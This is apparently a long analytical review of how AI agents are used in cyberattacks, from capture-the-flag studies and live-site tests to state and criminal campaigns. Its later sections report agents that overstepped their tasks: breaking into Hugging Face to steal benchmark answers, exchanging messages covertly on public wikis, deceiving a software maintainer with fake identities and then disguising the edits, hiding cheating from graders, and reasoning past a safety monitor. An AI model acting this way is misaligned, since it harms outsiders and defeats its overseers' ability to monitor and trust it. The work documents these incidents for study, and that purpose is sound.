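The organisers required a record of the run as well as a correct flag, and they rejected eight submissions over two years. Two of these would have passed an automatic check of the flag alone. In one, a person had told a supposedly autonomous agent which flaws to exploit. In the other, a script carried out several plausible calculations and then printed a flag that none of them had produced.

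In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. They followed 41 participants, who could use Anthropic's Claude models through a chat assistant. They also gave the puzzles to four agents, each with three of the same models.

The best agent solved 12 of the 17 puzzles and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $96. Like GPT-4 in the 2024 ranking, it had an advantage over the people because it got up to three attempts at each puzzle. It was also the best of 12 combinations. But nobody had published the puzzles before the contest, so it could not have remembered the solutions.

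Many contest participants did little more than pass commands and output between the assistant and the computer. They typically returned the output within 23 seconds of the assistant suggesting a command, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Before the contest, most had said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole puzzle and ask for a solution.

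People with relevant knowledge still helped. High-scoring teams told the assistant what they had noticed, such as a suspicious delay in a server's replies. Users with more experience of AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little. Beginners on hard puzzles tended to follow the assistant's mistaken approach because neither they nor the assistant detected the error.

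The best agent's developers later gave it occasional help on the five puzzles it had failed. It solved two of them, which raised its score to 5,700 points, enough for first place. On one puzzle, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program with a graphical interface on a machine that had no display. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and later suggested a broader search of the code, but the agent did the remaining work itself.

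That help raised the success rate from 71% to 82%, a much smaller gain than in AutoPenBench, where assistance tripled the number of solved tasks. This agent was stronger, so there was less for a person to add. The hints may have helped less than the increase suggests, because the developers knew which puzzles had gone wrong and did not report giving the agent the same extra time without help.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) includes another comparison that suggests a modest gain from human involvement. On 89 picoCTF puzzles, one system scored above the 88th percentile of human teams when it worked alone and at the 94th with a person in the loop. However, percentiles depend on how strong the competing teams are and don't show how many more puzzles the system solved with a person involved.

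An agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 also won a four-hour student contest in November 2025. Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) report in *STRIATUM-CTF* that the agent, entered by a team at Florida State University, scored 215 points, while the best human teams scored 205 and 200. They call this only a demonstration that such a win is possible, because it was a single event with a narrow margin. They describe the software in detail but not what the team's members did while it ran.

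The human role is specified for a separate set of 180 test runs on 15 puzzles. About every ten minutes, an operator interrupted the model and sent only the word "Continue", much like the stock message in the 2024 study, and gave no hints. The agent succeeded in 149 runs (83%). A flag counted only if the agent also produced a working exploit, which rules out lucky guesses and remembered flags, although a model could still reproduce a published exploit.

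Some players now leave the checking to software too. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes a live event at which an AI solver submitted the winning flag before its player realised he had won. The researchers also ran their own agent on a beginners' contest after it had ended. The organisers had told them that language models were not much help, but the agent collected all the puzzles, started a separate solver for each and solved twenty in under ten minutes.

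At Insomni'hack, another contest in the study, the top team used AI and solved 27 of 30 puzzles. One of the remaining three came as about eight gigabytes of data, too much for the team's tools to take in. Another was a video game that someone had to play by hand on a physical console, and the last required players to deceive the organisers in person.

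## Finding targets and attacking live websites

Outside a hacking contest, an attacker first has to find a vulnerable site worth attacking, and most experiments omit this step. The published evidence on it is one small test from February 2024 and a series of reports, mostly from companies that sell AI models or security services, about real attackers.

### Fifty old websites

Fang and colleagues ran their best GPT-4 agent on live websites as well as on their fifteen test sites. The researchers chose the live sites themselves. They filtered out the many sites that consist of fixed pages or come from well-secured templates, because these leave an attacker little to exploit. Among the rest, they looked for older sites, which they expected to be poorly maintained, and ended up with about 50.

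The agent found one vulnerability, a cross-site scripting flaw on a site that stored no personal information. The researchers found no concrete harm from the flaw. They tried to warn the site's creator but could not find contact details, so they kept the site's identity secret.

Fang and colleagues take the result as evidence that GPT-4 can autonomously find vulnerabilities in real websites. One example is enough to support that, but it does not show that GPT-4 can break into such sites, because the paper does not report that the agent exploited the flaw. The paper's conclusion goes too far in calling the study's results the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models, the most capable models of the time. The flaw on the live site caused no known harm, and the other attacks were on the researchers' own sites.

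Rohlf read the same result as a failure, because the researchers had picked sites that looked weak and the agent had found nothing significant on any of them. That is a fair description of the findings, but Rohlf is wrong to say that the researchers admitted the flaw was not exploitable. They say only that the site held no personal information. An attacker might still use a flaw of this kind to show visitors something false or send them to another site.

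The agent found one flaw in 50 live sites, but it is hard to judge that result because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Each of the fifteen test sites had a vulnerability, so every failure there was a miss. On the live sites, the agent may have found the only flaw or missed dozens. Having a human tester or a scanner work on the same sites would have given some idea of how many there were. The paper also does not state how many attempts the agent made on each site, or how often it reported a flaw that was not there.

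The success rate itself is imprecise, since one success in 50 gives a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 10.6%. A single run on each site would have cost about $210 at the average price from the test sites, and the one flaw found was of little value to anyone.

Fang and colleagues give legal and ethical reasons for using sandboxed websites, but they do not explain how probing 50 live sites fits with those reasons. They also do not mention asking the sites' owners for permission. The legal risk is probably one reason so few researchers have published similar tests.

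The researchers set the criteria, drew up the list of sites, and gave each one to the agent. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether GPT-4 could have picked promising sites itself.

### State-linked hackers with chat accounts

Real attackers were using language models by then, but the documented cases involved chat assistants. On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's services had been used by five government-linked hacking groups: two Chinese, one Russian, one Iranian and one North Korean. The disclosures were Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. OpenAI closed the accounts it had connected to the groups.

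The groups mostly used the models to look things up, translate and get help with programming. The Russian group researched satellite communications and radar technology and asked for help with simple scripts. The Iranian group had the models draft deceptive emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. One of the Chinese groups translated technical papers and asked about intelligence agencies.

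The North Korean group came closest to using a model to find targets. It asked models to name experts and organisations that work on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, and had them draft text for deceptive emails. Supplying those names is part of choosing a target, but a person still had to decide whom to approach, and people did everything that followed.

Both accounts describe what attackers had done with a chat assistant, which is poor evidence of what an agent could have done for them. Microsoft had not identified any significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited, incremental help beyond what existing software offered. Rohlf made a similar argument a few days later.

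The disclosures could also cover only groups that the companies recognised among OpenAI's customers, so they would not have included anyone running an open model on their own machine. But the eight open models that Fang and colleagues tested that month could not break into any of the fifteen sites, so few attackers are likely to have had a capable website-hacking agent that the companies missed.

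### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Two months earlier, it had detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

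According to Anthropic, the model did 80–90% of the tactical work in this case, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. Bengio and colleagues cite the 80–90% figure.

People chose the organisations to attack, built a framework that ran several copies of Claude and connected them to ordinary hacking tools, and misled the model about the purpose of the work to get it to cooperate. During an attack, they approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network, and decided which data to take. Between these decisions, the model mapped systems, tested for flaws, collected passwords and sorted what it found. These were supervised runs because people approved the main steps, even if the supervision took little time.

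Anthropic based its estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity in its own records. These are reasonable indicators, because nobody can type several requests a second for hours. However, Anthropic did not publish its calculation or say whether the percentage was a share of actions, hours worked or effort, each of which would give a different figure for the same operation.

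Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. If the attackers planned the campaign elsewhere or did some of the hacking by hand, that work would be missing from the total and the model's share would look too large. The company also first reported that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, then later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Outside researchers objected to the report within days. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the technology news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else, who got refusals and made-up answers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the attackers had relied on existing tools and invented nothing new. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold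 claims without evidence that others could verify.

Zugec's objection is the hardest to answer. Companies that describe an intrusion usually publish technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that other organisations can check their own systems, but Anthropic published none. It also had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and that its staff had caught the attackers, although admitting that Claude had helped break into companies and government agencies risked bad publicity.

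Beaumont's point is correct but, like Rohlf's about old attacks, it isn't evidence of who did the work. Tentler's doubt is much less convincing now that the models of 2026 can break into whole simulated networks unaided. Their success shows that such an operation is possible now, but it doesn't confirm that Claude did 80–90% of the work in September 2025.

Some of the report's findings support the sceptics. Claude often overstated its results and occasionally made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because somebody had to check the results before relying on them.

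### More than a thousand online shops

Snorre Fagerland, a threat researcher at the security company NorForge who publishes under his first name, was able to read the control panels that attackers used in a campaign in autumn 2026. He searched the internet for panels that hackers had left unprotected. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 that were probably in malicious use. They belonged to copies of Cairn, a free program that coordinates several agents.

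Each attack in Cairn is a "project" with a starting point and a goal. Agents post their discoveries on a shared board, use everything posted there to decide what to try next, and continue until they reach the goal. A human operator can also post hints on the board, so an attack does not necessarily run unattended.

Fourteen of the panels, which together listed over 1,100 projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking actor. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters article, reports attacks on more than 1,200 sites by mid-October. The figures may differ because they count different things, or because the campaign was still growing. Reuters describes the actor as a single hacker, while Snorre, who grouped the panels by shared features, also refers to a group.

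The attacks began on 25 September and breached websites of more than 100 companies. The victims, which Reuters identified from the panels, included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Snorre told Reuters that the case was real-life evidence of commercial agents completing complex intrusions without human intervention.

People had narrowed down the targets before the agents started. A typical task gave the agents a list of websites in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, described as real online shops with substantial traffic where software had already verified that visitors could place orders. Snorre believes the actor largely automated feeding such tasks to the agents. If so, someone decided what kind of site to attack, but perhaps nobody looked at most of the individual victims. Fang and colleagues had drawn up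 their list of 50 in a broadly similar way, by setting criteria and filtering.

The agents did some of the searching for targets themselves. One task named a large company's site, but the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched digital records for other systems connected with the company. They found a control panel with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had used it to run commands on the server. Snorre, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed. In 2024, GPT-4 had often stuck with one kind of attack, and moving to another system is a much bigger change of plan than trying a different attack.

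The actor's instructions outlined preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. People had also installed the panels, rented the servers and connected the models, which were apparently China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code. Snorre thinks the aim was to gain lasting access to shops' payment systems and make money from it later. People presumably intended to do that last part themselves too.

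Snorre estimated that the models cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per successful intrusion. Averaged over all the sites, that is just over $4 each, almost exactly what a ten-minute run of GPT-4 had cost in the 2024 study. But a successful intrusion now took about 23 hours of work, and the successes alone add up to some 2,300 hours. The campaign had lasted only about 500 hours by then, so the agents must have been attacking several sites at a time.

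*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran, who cites the $50 figure and argues that agents fundamentally change the economics of exploiting flaws. The figure shows that the models are cheap to run, but it excludes the cost of servers and setup labour, and there is no matching figure for what the attackers earned. Reuters could not establish how much data they took, if any. Deere found no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said that the affected site carried only product support information.

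The number of real intrusions is also slightly uncertain, because the count of 100 comes largely from the panels, which record what the agents reported, and agents sometimes report successes they have not had. SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged that attackers had got in, Deere had taken "remediation actions", and Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. The other victims did not reply to Reuters. These answers make it unlikely that the agents invented most of their results, but only a handful of companies gave them.

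Snorre could see only operators who had left their panels open. He found no obvious sign of state-sponsored attacks and assumed that state-sponsored groups know how to protect their panels. More careful attackers may also supervise their agents more closely, because they have more to lose from being noticed.

Victims usually have less evidence of how autonomous an attack was. In the same month, the coding platform OpenCode suffered an attack that its founder attributed to an autonomous AI model working non-stop for 48 hours. According to Forlini, the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent their money. A company in that position can see that the requests never stop, which suggests automation, but not whether a person is reading the results and redirecting the agent.

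### Why 1 in 50 and 100 in 1,200 are not comparable

The two live results, a 2% success rate in 2024 and about 8% in 2026, measure different things, so they don't show a trend.

| | February 2024 test | Autumn 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | About 50 | More than 1,200 |
| How people selected them | Older sites, not static or built from secured templates | Working online shops with substantial traffic in four countries |
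| What counted as a success | Finding a flaw | Breaking in |
| Successes | 1 site | More than 100 companies |
| Time | 10-minute limit in the main experiment | About 23 hours per successful intrusion |
| Basis for the count | The researchers' own report | The attackers' panels, with confirmation from a few victims |

The choice of sites affects the rate as much as the agent's skill does. A busy shop's logins, payments and database give an attacker more to try than an abandoned site does, but the shop is also more likely to have staff who install updates. Nobody knows how many sites in either group were vulnerable, so neither rate shows what share of the flaws the agents found.

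The differing definitions of success, by contrast, make the gap between the two results look smaller. The single flaw found in 2024 would have counted in the later campaign only if the agent had used it to get in, so the 2024 score might well have been zero by that standard. If finding a flaw had been enough in 2026, the total would probably have been higher than 100.

The later result is also uncertain because it divides a number of companies by a number of sites, and one company may own several sites. The attacks were still going on when Reuters counted, so some apparent failures may have been unfinished attacks. Even without these problems, the 2024 sample would be too small to establish a rise, since 8% lies within its 95% interval.

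The agents' actions are better evidence of progress. In 2024, an agent found one minor flaw and, as far as the paper reports, did nothing with it, whereas in 2026 agents broke into large companies' websites.

### Google's attack without a human in the loop

On 16 November 2026, four weeks after Snorre's report, Google's threat analysts described an attack that they believe was the first to run entirely without human involvement. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says in its subtitle that agentic activity by attackers has crossed "a significant threshold". Otto (2026) describes the attack in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

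The system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", combines several agents and uses both leading commercial models and models that run on the attackers' own machines. It continuously compares the code of widely used programs before and after security updates to infer what flaw each update fixed, then writes an exploit and launches it. Xiao and colleagues had shown in June that models could turn updates into exploits in a laboratory, on targets that people had prepared, but these attackers connected that process directly to live attacks.

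The usual order is to start from a website and look for a flaw in it, as Fang and colleagues' agent and the agents in Cairn did. An attacker can instead start from a flaw in a common program and attack any site that runs the program and has not yet installed the update that fixes it. Choosing a victim is then mostly a matter of searching, which software has done for years.

People were still involved in the operation. Somebody wrote the system and left comments in Russian, which is why Google thinks the hackers speak Russian, though it has not named a group or a state. A configuration file had instructions to enter the keys for AI services there and not in a chat, so a person had to set up the system and give it access to the models. Such keys normally belong to a paid account, though attackers also steal them.

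Somebody probably also set the scope of the attacks. Victim data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. A system that attacked every vulnerable site it found would be unlikely to hit such a narrow group. But this is only indirect evidence, since the sites may simply have used the same program.

"Without a human in the loop" therefore refers to the intrusion itself, from working out the flaw to launching the exploit. Snorre had made much the same claim about the online shops, so whether Google's case was "first" depends on what one counts. The main difference is that Google's system also produced its own exploits from new updates, continuously and without waiting to be given the next task.

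Google, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the subject. Its shorter post from the same day, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes the company's own AI product for defending against such attacks. However, Google's analysts recovered the attackers' code and scripts, which are better evidence of how a system works than the traffic a victim sees.

Speed is the clearest advantage of working this way, but the attackers gave up stealth for it, since their tools left conspicuous traces. Exploits produced quickly may also fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them. An attacker who collects exploits from the internet has to sort the few good ones from the rest, but an agent can do this by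 testing each one on a live site.

Google also counted 22 zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count does not show how many of the 22 involved AI, and better detection could account for some of the increase.

### When "no end-to-end attack" went out of date

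In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody had yet reported an attack that AI carried out end to end. They knew about the espionage campaign, but it was not such an attack because people had made the critical decisions. That month, Google reported that attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agentic tools.

In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers. That use includes far more than agents, such as deceptive emails and research. By September, Google had reported a case in which agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours.

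Press accounts of that case differ on who carried out the initial intrusion. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attackers used agents both to break into a cloud system and to run the campaign that followed. CyberInsider reports that an attacker broke into the cloud system and then set up the agents there with prewritten instructions. If CyberInsider is right, a person may have carried out the initial intrusion, and the case would not count as end to end.

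Criminals used agents in other campaigns that summer. According to Claims Journal, the Israeli security company Gambit Security reported in August that Russian-speaking extortionists had used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. In September, Gambit documented another campaign driven by agents, which breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. The numbers of victims and stolen records do not show how often a person intervened.

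Whether the autumn cases are end to end depends on where an attack begins and ends. Bengio and colleagues' attack chain ends with the attacker's final objective. In the campaign against online shops, the agents gained and kept access, as instructed, but the attackers still had to turn that access into money. Google's case more plausibly covers the whole technical intrusion, because the system worked out the flaws itself and people did not intervene at any stage.

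If an attack starts after people have set a target or scope, the February 2026 statement by Bengio and colleagues was accurate at the time but is now out of date. If it starts with the decision to attack someone, none of these campaigns contradicts the statement, because people named the 30 organisations in 2025, specified the kind of shop in 2026, and probably set the limits of the French campaign. The July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face was different, because no criminal had sent the OpenAI agent that broke in.

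## Who sets the goal, and agents that go beyond it

An agent can carry out a whole attack unattended and still pursue only the target people gave it. In the experiments of 2023 and early 2024, people always set the goal, whether it was to take over a practice machine or to hack a particular website. Even when GPT-4 tested live sites, it worked from a list. Most of these agents ran in isolation, so the results don't show what they would have done with more freedom.

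By 2026, agents were attacking outsiders without being asked to. In the cases known so far, they did so while working on a task that people had set.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, an anonymous user gave an agent called ChaosGPT five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The user let it run without approving each step and posted a video of the result. ChaosGPT was a version of AutoGPT, the program that mostly wrote plans for Happe and Cito.

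The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons and took notes on the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It tried to recruit a second agent, which ran on GPT-3.5 and refused to help. Threatening messages appeared on a Twitter account in its name. The agent obtained no weapon and is not known to have broken into anything.

ChaosGPT was not a real exception, because the user supplied all five goals. The model chose the steps, which were only web searches and social media posts. Its failure is not very reassuring, since no model of the time could have achieved such goals. ChaosGPT did show that someone would give an agent a destructive goal almost as soon as the software existed.

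### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

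Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been undergoing testing on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model must write working exploits for known flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewers that the company uses in its products. OpenAI had not given them direct internet access, but they still reached outside systems.

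The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their exercises, and between 10 and 13 July they broke in to look for them. They chose the target themselves and chose to take the answers instead of working them out. According to OpenAI's later technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. During the same attack, they used four accounts on other companies' services.

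Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the exposed credentials. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI traced the activity to agents in many separate test runs. An internal research model did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. The agents left messages for one another, and one agent's discoveries became available to others working on different exercises. OpenAI had not provided this channel, and nobody had told the agents to cooperate.

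"End to end" fairly describes the part of the intrusion that Hugging Face could see, since no person directed the agents from their arrival to the theft of the code. But people at OpenAI had started the runs and set the exercises that led to the intrusion, though those exercises did not include breaking into Hugging Face.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. The task was a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated company network. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the model makers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

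AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

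The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm. One member of the public opened some of the code, but suspected what it was and used a secure environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

AISI had set the agent the goal of solving the challenge, and the agent pursued that goal throughout, but it chose on its own to deceive a stranger. It seems to have treated the project as a way to get the flag, although the project was unrelated to the test.

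### Attacks during research tasks

The agents in both July cases had been assigned to hack something. Two cases that became public in September 2026 are more worrying in one respect, because the agents were doing research rather than a hacking task.

On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a quiet German wiki for programmers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, writes that the agents were working on a web research benchmark with supposedly controlled web access. They found that they could write on public wikis and used them to exchange thousands of messages about the benchmark.

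Security Affairs' *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* reports between 15,000 and 18,000 edits from May to July, citing the independent safety researchers who found them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that the agents also fought the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. OpenAI called this a misalignment incident and said on X that it and others needed to be more open about such behaviour.

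"Hijacked" describes the flood of messages well enough, but writing on a wiki that is open to the public isn't breaking into it. The same caution applies to "reached" in the title of Nolan (2026), *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, because an agent can reach a site without getting past any protection.

The Australian case is closer to an ordinary hack. In late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal on 18 June. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that Services Australia, a government agency, administers the portal, and that the agent was researching public spending on medicines during internal work at OpenAI. Research on that topic does not call for attacking a government system.

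*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* refers to "health care records", which could suggest patients' files, but the other accounts describe only files on a statistics portal. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that the government was still investigating whether the agent had breached other systems when Albanese made the announcement. Albanese also criticised OpenAI's response to the incident, which took three months to become public.

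### Pursuing the task by unapproved means

The simplest explanation is that the agents were trying to complete their assignments and ignored limits that people took for granted. OpenAI describes its models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. At Hugging Face, the agents looked for answers to the test, and on the German wiki they discussed a benchmark. If they had wanted access or influence for its own sake, at least some of their activity would probably have been unrelated to the tasks.

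In one version of this, which AI researchers call reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. The agent that submitted another puzzle's flag in Turtayev and colleagues' experiments did this on a small scale. The agents at Hugging Face did much the same, but the answers they were trying to get belonged to another company.

OpenAI found that training had encouraged the habit. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that cheating of this kind and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both increased over the training runs that led up to the incident.

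### Careless test design

In all these cases, people had also made the attacks easier. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests, and the benchmark's creators had suggested that some were impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. That figure fits well with the explanation that the agents cheated because they had no honest way to succeed, but it doesn't prove it, because agents on hard tasks also run for longer and so have more time to find the messages.

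OpenAI had also received warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet a day later.

AISI's test had similar problems. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI had nothing in place to watch the test as it ran, so it noticed the attack through general security monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents involved different failures but that in all of them "they weren't being monitored". Marius Hobbhahn,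 who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, however, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice".

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its own tests, in which it had told Claude models that they had no internet access when, because of an error, they did. Each model had to find a flag on a fictional target, and none was told which systems were off limits.

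| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it dealt with signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
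| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

When Anthropic first disclosed three of these incidents in July, it regarded them mainly as operational failures because it believed the models' statements that everything was simulated. It withdrew that judgment in September, after showing separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the run without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack.

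Test design therefore explains how the agents got the opportunity, but it explains poorly why they took it. AISI points out that some of its agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. The models also behaved differently in the same set of tests. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 count. The gap may be somewhat misleading because the runs were not independent, as some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

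### Misaligned goals

The third explanation is that something is wrong with what the models are trying to do. How well it fits depends on what "misaligned" means. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects its limits. By that standard, all of these agents were misaligned. There is hardly any evidence for the stronger claim that they had aims of their own, separate from their tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*, published in August, similarly says that no model in the cases known by then had decided on its own to attack random targets.

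The best evidence about the weaker claim comes from AISI's replays of its incident. In AISI's test, as in some earlier scaffolds, a summary periodically replaced the full record of the run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the outside world, and separately asked the model about the situation.

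With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it went on with the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

Explicitly telling the model not to attack made much more difference. When the researchers added a section with this instruction to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 samples. That is still too many for a model that is supposed to follow instructions, but the drop suggests that AISI could have made the original attack much less likely with a clear rule.

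Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos 5 and other models gave about whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

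The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic calls the same pattern biased reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It found that the monitor would have missed Mythos 5's attack with the software package, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

Some agents also tried to hide what they had done, which is harder to explain as overeagerness. Mythos 5 disguised its actions after somebody publicly challenged its code, and AISI saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" in the agent's activity. Some of OpenAI's models tried to alter their outputs or records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. But they wrote openly about this in their reasoning, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers.

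These attempts suggest that the models could distinguish between solving a task as intended and getting credit for it, and that they sometimes pursued the credit. If so, the first and third explanations overlap, because a model that pursues credit by any route has a different goal from the one its testers meant to give it, even though the two goals usually lead to the same behaviour. Such a model is still very different from one that attacks outsiders for a purpose of its own.

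Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Australian case is a reason to doubt this, at least for OpenAI's models, since that agent was looking up spending on medicines. But OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and standing instructions.

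Some newer models behave better than earlier ones, and others behave worse. In Anthropic's replica of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

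All these later results come from simulations, and the models increasingly recognise this. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay of the July incident because the model so often recognised that it was in a simulation. In Anthropic's replica, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might hold back on the real internet, but Mythos 5 had wrongly stated that its surroundings were simulated when it was on the real internet.

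## How to grade autonomy, applied to the evidence

People have used "autonomous" to describe both GPT-4's ten-minute runs on prepared test sites and an intrusion at Hugging Face that nobody ordered. Researchers have published several scales that could make such claims comparable. The scales give similar ratings to simple cases, such as a chatbot that only gives advice, but different ratings to most hacking agents because they measure different things.

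### Four scales

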